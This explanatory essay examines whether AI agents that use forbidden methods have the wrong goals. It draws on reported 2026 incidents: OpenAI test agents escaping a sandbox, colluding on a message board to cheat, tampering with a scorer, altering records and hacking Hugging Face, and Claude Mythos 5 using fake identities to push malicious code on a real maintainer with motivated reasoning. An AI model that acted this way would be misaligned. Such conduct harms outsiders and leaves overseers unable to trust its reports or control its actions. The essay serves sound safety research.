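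Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. However, OpenAI moved the principle about controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can explicitly override it. OpenAI also added a note that models should not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. The note closes one gap in the rule against forgery, since it bars an agent from having another agent invent the numbers.

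The new version also changes how OpenAI classifies failures. In 2025, OpenAI listed "misaligned goals" separately from "execution errors". One example of misaligned goals was a model that deletes all of a user's files when asked to clean up the desktop. Christiano would not call this misalignment if the model had misunderstood the request. The 2026 version has a single category for failures that originate with the model, though Mowshowitz would have preferred to keep the two separate.

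Microsoft AI has also drafted limits on what the models it develops itself may do, in its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Microsoft published the draft on 14 September 2026 and invited feedback (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The draft is meant to keep the models under human control. It bans certain actions (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

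If a ban of this kind covered forgery, an agent that missed the deadline rather than forge anything would have done the right thing, even if nobody would ever have noticed. Training would have to account for this, because a reward that counts only finished tasks gives the honest agent 0 points and the forger 10, which would teach the agent to break the ban.

*SpecEval* (2025) describes how Anthropic, which develops Claude, trains its models on behavioural principles it calls a "constitution". Mowshowitz contrasts this document's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. In Mowshowitz's view, the contrast widened in October 2026, when OpenAI cut back its guidance on loving humanity and being curious and treated the cuts as a matter of style.

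If character restrains the agent, then the limit is part of what the agent cares about. An honest agent doesn't want to forge data, so it needs neither a penalty nor a specific rule against doing so. If training succeeds, the limit will hold when nobody is checking and cover kinds of dishonesty that nobody thought to list. But it is hard to tell whether training has succeeded, because an agent that only fears detection may behave just as well in every test. An agent that relies on judgement may also be easier to talk into an exception than one that follows a flat rule.

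Whatever approach a company prefers, its document states the goal it gives the model, and the model may learn a different one. *SpecEval* notes that significant gaps remain despite developers' promises that their models will comply, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. In 2026, some AI agents broke explicit limits while working on their tasks.

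### Do limits rule out good ideas?

Tight limits may exclude some of the unfamiliar methods that make capable systems useful. In a passage of the 2026 Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which follows instructions only literally "fails to use its capabilities where they are most needed", in cases people did not fully anticipate. But OpenAI is also wary of a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, so it asks the model to point out what the person may have overlooked and then leave the decision to them.

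How much a limit hinders a system depends a great deal on whether it forbids certain methods or permits only certain methods. In the five-by-five grid, forbidding the centre square leaves 34 of the 70 shortest routes to the corner. Permitting only the routes the designers have demonstrated might leave one or two, and these may be useless once the coin moves. Similarly, the rules of Go allowed Move 37, but limiting AlphaGo to moves experts would consider might have excluded it.

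A system that finds a promising method outside its limits could ask for permission. This recovers some of the ideas lost to those limits, but people may turn down the best ones because they don't understand them. On the other hand, OpenAI warned in 2025 that users may get into the habit of confirming everything if a model keeps asking them to confirm trivial actions.

Limits are less restrictive when people can check them without understanding the agent's method. A referee could see that AlphaGo's Move 37 was legal without knowing why it was good. Similarly, a client can check whether an agent went over its budget or opened files it had no permission to read, even if the client can't follow its analysis. Requiring the agent to use only reasoning that the client can follow would be far more restrictive. A ban on manipulating people is hard to classify in this way, because a client may reasonably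 insist on it, but checking it requires understanding what the agent is doing and why.

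## Does a forbidden method show that a system has the wrong goal?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had loosened the models' safeguards for the test. About 1,200 agents had been using an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack, as Greenblatt reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

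OpenAI had plainly not wanted this, but commentators disagreed about whether the agents had the wrong goal. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, did not think they had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he says in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, agreed. So did Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, quoted in Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, who thought the models had followed the goal OpenAI set in the cleverest way they could think of. If they are right, the fault lies in the goal the agents were given, as it did with the CoastRunners boat.

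Critics of this view pointed to the test's standard prompts, which are public. These prompts name the server to attack and the flaw to use, and they say that success by an unrelated technique does not count. OpenAI has not published the exact prompts it used, but an attack on another company would have followed them only if OpenAI had radically changed the standard ones. The critics concluded that the agents were seeking a score rather than doing the task.

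Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is a fair word if it means conduct far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model had developed malicious goals of its own. He said hacking another company was still "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to complete the task. Greenblatt and two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

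### Four explanations for one forbidden method

The agent that forges data to deliver a client's report by Friday may have been given a badly specified task. The client asked for a report by Friday but never said the data had to be real, and the agent did exactly what the client had written. Woodward and Stamos explained the break-in in roughly this way.

The agent might instead be mistaken about what is allowed. It may think that the job is a rehearsal with an invented client and that made-up figures will therefore do no harm.

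Training may instead have given the system the goal of scoring well. If an automatic checker scored its reports in training, the system may have learned to satisfy the checker rather than the client.

Finally, the system may have the right goal but no regard for limits. Its goal is to get the client a report on time, and it treats the ban on forgery as an obstacle. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described something like this to Nolan. He said that as models become better at planning, they often break users' rules, for example by fabricating research results because that is easier.

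All four agents forge the data, but they react differently when the instructions or the facts change.

| Change | Badly specified task | Mistaken belief | Goal of scoring well | No regard for limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client forbids made-up data | Stops forging | May continue, if it thinks the ban applies only to real clients | Stops only if forging would now lower its score | Continues |
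| The agent learns that the client is real | Continues | Stops forging | Continues | Continues |
| The agent learns that the checker will pass a blank page | Still writes a report | Still writes a report | Hands in a blank page | Still writes a report |

A blank page can get a high score from the checker without giving the client a report. An agent that wants the client to have a report gains nothing by handing it in.

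The right remedy also depends on which explanation is correct. Clearer instructions help if the task was badly specified, and better information helps if the agent was mistaken. If the agent wants a good score, a checker that is harder to fool may help, but the agent may also learn to cheat more carefully. An agent with no regard for limits has to learn to give them some weight. Whether such an agent has "the wrong goal" depends on whether limits count as part of the goal.

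Real systems may combine several of these faults. Since behaviour can't rule out every other goal, no experiment will prove one explanation correct, but experiments can still show that some explanations predict badly.

### What the Hugging Face agents seem to have wanted

If OpenAI used prompts like the public ones, a badly specified task explains little of the agents' behaviour, because the prompts ruled out what they did. According to Nolan, METR had found that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat so often in other tests that METR could not assess its abilities with confidence. But GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity in the attack. Most of it came from an unreleased model that the investigators called the "highly-persistent internal model".

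A mistaken belief about what was allowed doesn't explain the cheating well either, because an agent that believed its method was allowed would have had no reason to hide it. The agents had read the research paper about the test and wrongly thought the scorer would fail anyone who had clearly cheated. They therefore worked on making their cheating look legitimate, and some tried to alter the records of what they had done.

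It is harder to tell whether the agents had a goal of scoring well or lacked regard for limits. Each agent had to find a "flag", a piece of secret text that proves success. Within four hours of the first message on the board, the agents had a way to work out the flags without doing the tasks. An agent that wanted only the flag could have submitted it and stopped. Instead, the agents called those that had seen a flag this way "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to disqualify them, and spent days trying to find out how to fool it. This makes sense if they wanted the scorer's approval, but it brought them no closer to doing the tasks as OpenAI had set them.

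However, some agents ended their own runs, giving up their own chance of success, to gather information about the scorer for the others. If the goal was a good score, it wasn't always the agent's own score. Other agents joined the attack to find solutions to particular tasks or to obtain shared resources, which disregard for limits would explain just as well. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is consistent with both explanations. Its lessons for alignment include reward hacking, which means getting a high score by gaming the test, and persistence, which is valuable but "can amplify misalignment".

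### The experiments that Hua and Singh proposed

The transcripts record what the agents did in one situation, and the four explanations differ mainly in what they predict the agents would do in others. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* describes the experiments Hua and Singh would run with unrestricted access to OpenAI.

One test is to tell the model that OpenAI's researchers will be watching its progress closely. If it then cheats less, it probably already knew they would object, which counts against the explanation that it mistakenly believed cheating was acceptable. But the result would not distinguish between the other explanations. A model that wants a good score may cheat less because it expects the researchers to lower its score, and a model with no regard for limits may do so because it expects them to stop it.

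Another experiment would train the model further on invented documents to make it believe in a new law, under which it would be investigated and possibly deleted for hacking an outside company. A model that cares only about its score on the current task should hack anyway, while one that cares about what happens to it afterwards should hesitate. Smith and colleagues found that researchers would first have to check that the model believes the law exists.

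Hua and Singh would use the same technique to test whether a model will give up reward in order to be released. The model would believe that the grader rewards one action, while a different action makes OpenAI more likely to release it. If it chooses the second action, its goals extend beyond the test. Hua and Singh point out that this need not be bad, although some very dangerous goals require it.

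Another proposed experiment would test how far the model would go to claim success. The model would manage the beds in a simulated hospital and be told to maintain a certain occupancy rate, which it could do by sending home patients who still need care. The experiment would show how little weight the model gives to limits, but not whether it is pursuing the task or the score, because the occupancy rate is both.

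They expected such experiments to help explain similar conduct by Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, have since run a simpler experiment in which they changed the facts given to one Claude model and watched whether it stopped.

### Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real

In July 2026, AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 on challenges that required it to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press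 the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The task's instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 first tried methods within the rules and failed, and that Anthropic thought the error had made success by such methods "very difficult, if not impossible". But the difficulty of the task did not give the model permission to attack strangers. The model also disregarded its instructions in other runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it attempted the prohibited route in 7 of the 10 runs with the faulty instructions.

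A mistaken belief seemed a more promising explanation, because Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation for AISI. Long tasks produce more text than a model can handle at once, so the model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced words like "personas" with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the attack would affect real people, and that the maintainer was not an authorised target. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated tools and no internet access.

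The clarifications did not change the attack rate, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs even with all 16 in place. When the researchers stopped and asked it directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they then added a section headed with a direct order not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

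None of the four explanations fits all of these results. If a mistaken belief were the whole cause, the model should have stopped when it learned the facts. If it had no regard for limits, the order should not have stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. A badly specified task better explains why the order worked, but one of the 16 clarifications had already excluded the maintainer from the authorised targets, and the model ignored it. A goal of scoring well could explain why the order worked and the clarification did not, if the model expected a penalty for breaking such a direct order, but the experiment did not test this.

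The edited summaries also gave the model conflicting information, because they still listed the malicious change among the possible next steps, a few lines away from the clarifications. Järviniemi and colleagues add that limits on a task would normally appear in the developer's or user's instructions, not in a summary of earlier work. They still find it concerning that the order did not always stop the attack.

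Mythos 5's response to one clarification is especially hard to reconcile with any of the four explanations. According to the clarification, nothing in the test network used the software project's releases, so the attack could not lead to the flag. All four explanations treat the forbidden method as a means of completing the task, getting the flag or earning a good score. An agent with any of these goals should have dropped the plan if it accepted the clarification, but Mythos 5 continued. When the researchers questioned it after each turn, it answered more and more often that attacking the maintainer would help with its task.

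### Beliefs that suit the plan

Mythos 5 also said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, though the runs gave it little reason to think so. Another model, Claude Opus 5, reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen during the 25 runs and judged that the evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and for a link in one.

Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasons that Mythos 5 gave when they asked it whether the maintainer was real. In 90 per cent of its answers, it took the project's file of instructions for Claude as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted in the exercise, but plenty of human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude to write code. In 17 per cent, it argued that a real exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. This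 assumes that the exercise called for the attack. In 12 per cent, it treated dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulation, although the year really was 2026.

All these errors supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers found no clearly invalid reasoning for the conclusion that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect the motive was to complete the assigned task, but say this is difficult to analyse.

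This complicates the idea of a mistaken belief. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reviews four earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. The people running the tests had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Those models at least had a reason to believe they were in a simulation, although, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased there too.

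Christiano's assistant buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, but would switch to oranges on learning of the preference. A belief that changes to suit the plan won't correct the plan in this way. Kosoy asked how to tell a mistake from a different goal, which is hard to do here. The model got a fact wrong, but it seems to have done so because of what it was trying to do.

As an explanation, AISI's researchers suggest that training may have favoured models that reason their way to whatever conclusions help them finish their tasks, whether or not the evidence supports those conclusions. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, such reasoning could also make misconduct harder to detect. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident because the model's false reasoning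 made its actions look justified.

Mythos 5's answers may not reveal the beliefs behind its actions, which weakens any argument that relies on them. Asking it whether the maintainer is real may put it in a different frame of mind from the one in which it attacks. The results depend on how the question is worded, too. Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, also often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm a real person. But when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Claude models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

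### The effect of timing

The mistaken belief looks more important in Anthropic's own replays than in AISI's. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from early points in the run. When Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to outsiders into the model's earlier reasoning, the figure fell to 13 per cent. Editing the record made little difference once the attack was under way. In replays from the middle of the attack or near its end, Mythos 5 stopped of its own accord in 2 per cent of cases, and in 5 per cent when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggested that the attack had a kind of "momentum".

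The two sets of results are compatible. By the time AISI made its edits, Mythos 5 had already opened an account under a false identity, published a misleading bug report and planned its next steps. At that point it behaved like agent A in the grid, which keeps going to the corner when the coin is somewhere else. At the start, before the model had committed to a plan, a thought about harm usually prevented the attack.

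The kind of edit may matter as much as the timing. AISI added facts to a summary and left the model to work out what followed from them, whereas Anthropic added the conclusion to what looked like the model's own reasoning. A model may have the relevant fact and never consider it. In AISI's replays, the models reasoned explicitly about harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. To separate the effects of timing and content, researchers would have to test both kinds of edit at both stages.

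Anthropic also listed limits to its method. A Claude model simulated the tools' responses in the longer replays, and the company relied on automatic classifiers that it could not fully check by hand. Anthropic was assessing its own product, although its verdict was not lenient. It called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had not seen such social engineering against real people in any earlier incident or internal test. But it judged the overreach slightly less severe than in one of the earlier incidents, because the model had tried permitted methods first.

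UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as a model reliably acting as intended, "including respecting the limits it has been given". By that definition, the model's use of a forbidden method was itself the failure, so AISI could class the incident as an alignment failure without determining the model's goal. The goal still matters for predicting what the model will do next and deciding how to correct it.

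### Same tasks, different methods

The task a model is given does not by itself determine its method, because different models go about the same task differently. Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges and found large differences in how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
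|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Opus 4.8 often reached its text limit before finishing a run, so its figure might otherwise have been higher. Mythos 5 attacked an outsider in three runs out of five, and Opus 5 did so in one out of a hundred. A hard challenge may lead a model to attack an outsider, but it can't explain this difference, which must come from the models themselves. This counts against the view that a model that attacks outsiders has merely done what people asked, since other models faced the same challenges and rarely or never did so.

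A model's rate of cheating doesn't by itself show whether it has learned the intended goal or a goal of scoring well, because the rate also depends on the model's skill. For example, two models might cheat on every task they can't solve honestly and on no others. If one can solve 99 per cent of the tasks honestly and the other 40 per cent, the first will cheat in 1 per cent of runs and the second in 60 per cent, even though they differ only in skill.

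But skill can make a model more likely to cheat when the cheating itself is difficult. The two models that never tried to deliver an attack had different reasons. In its written reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly rejected the attack as harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 may therefore have held back because it couldn't see how to succeed. The more capable OpenAI models that followed it, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did deliver attacks. Despite its score of zero in this test, GPT-5.5 was among the models that often continued the attack in replays of the Mythos 5 incident, where another model had already done much of the work.

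Opus 5.5's restraint is hard to interpret because the newer Claude models, which attacked far less than Mythos 5, also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra's attacks, by contrast, may overstate what it would do to a real target, because in 89 per cent of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. AISI's researchers point out that the attacks were outside its instructions either way, and they advise evaluators to treat such conduct as important evidence even when a model says that it is in a simulation.

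The same doubt applies to later models. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model was treating its behavioural tests as tests. In 43 per cent of transcripts, it found signs that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.
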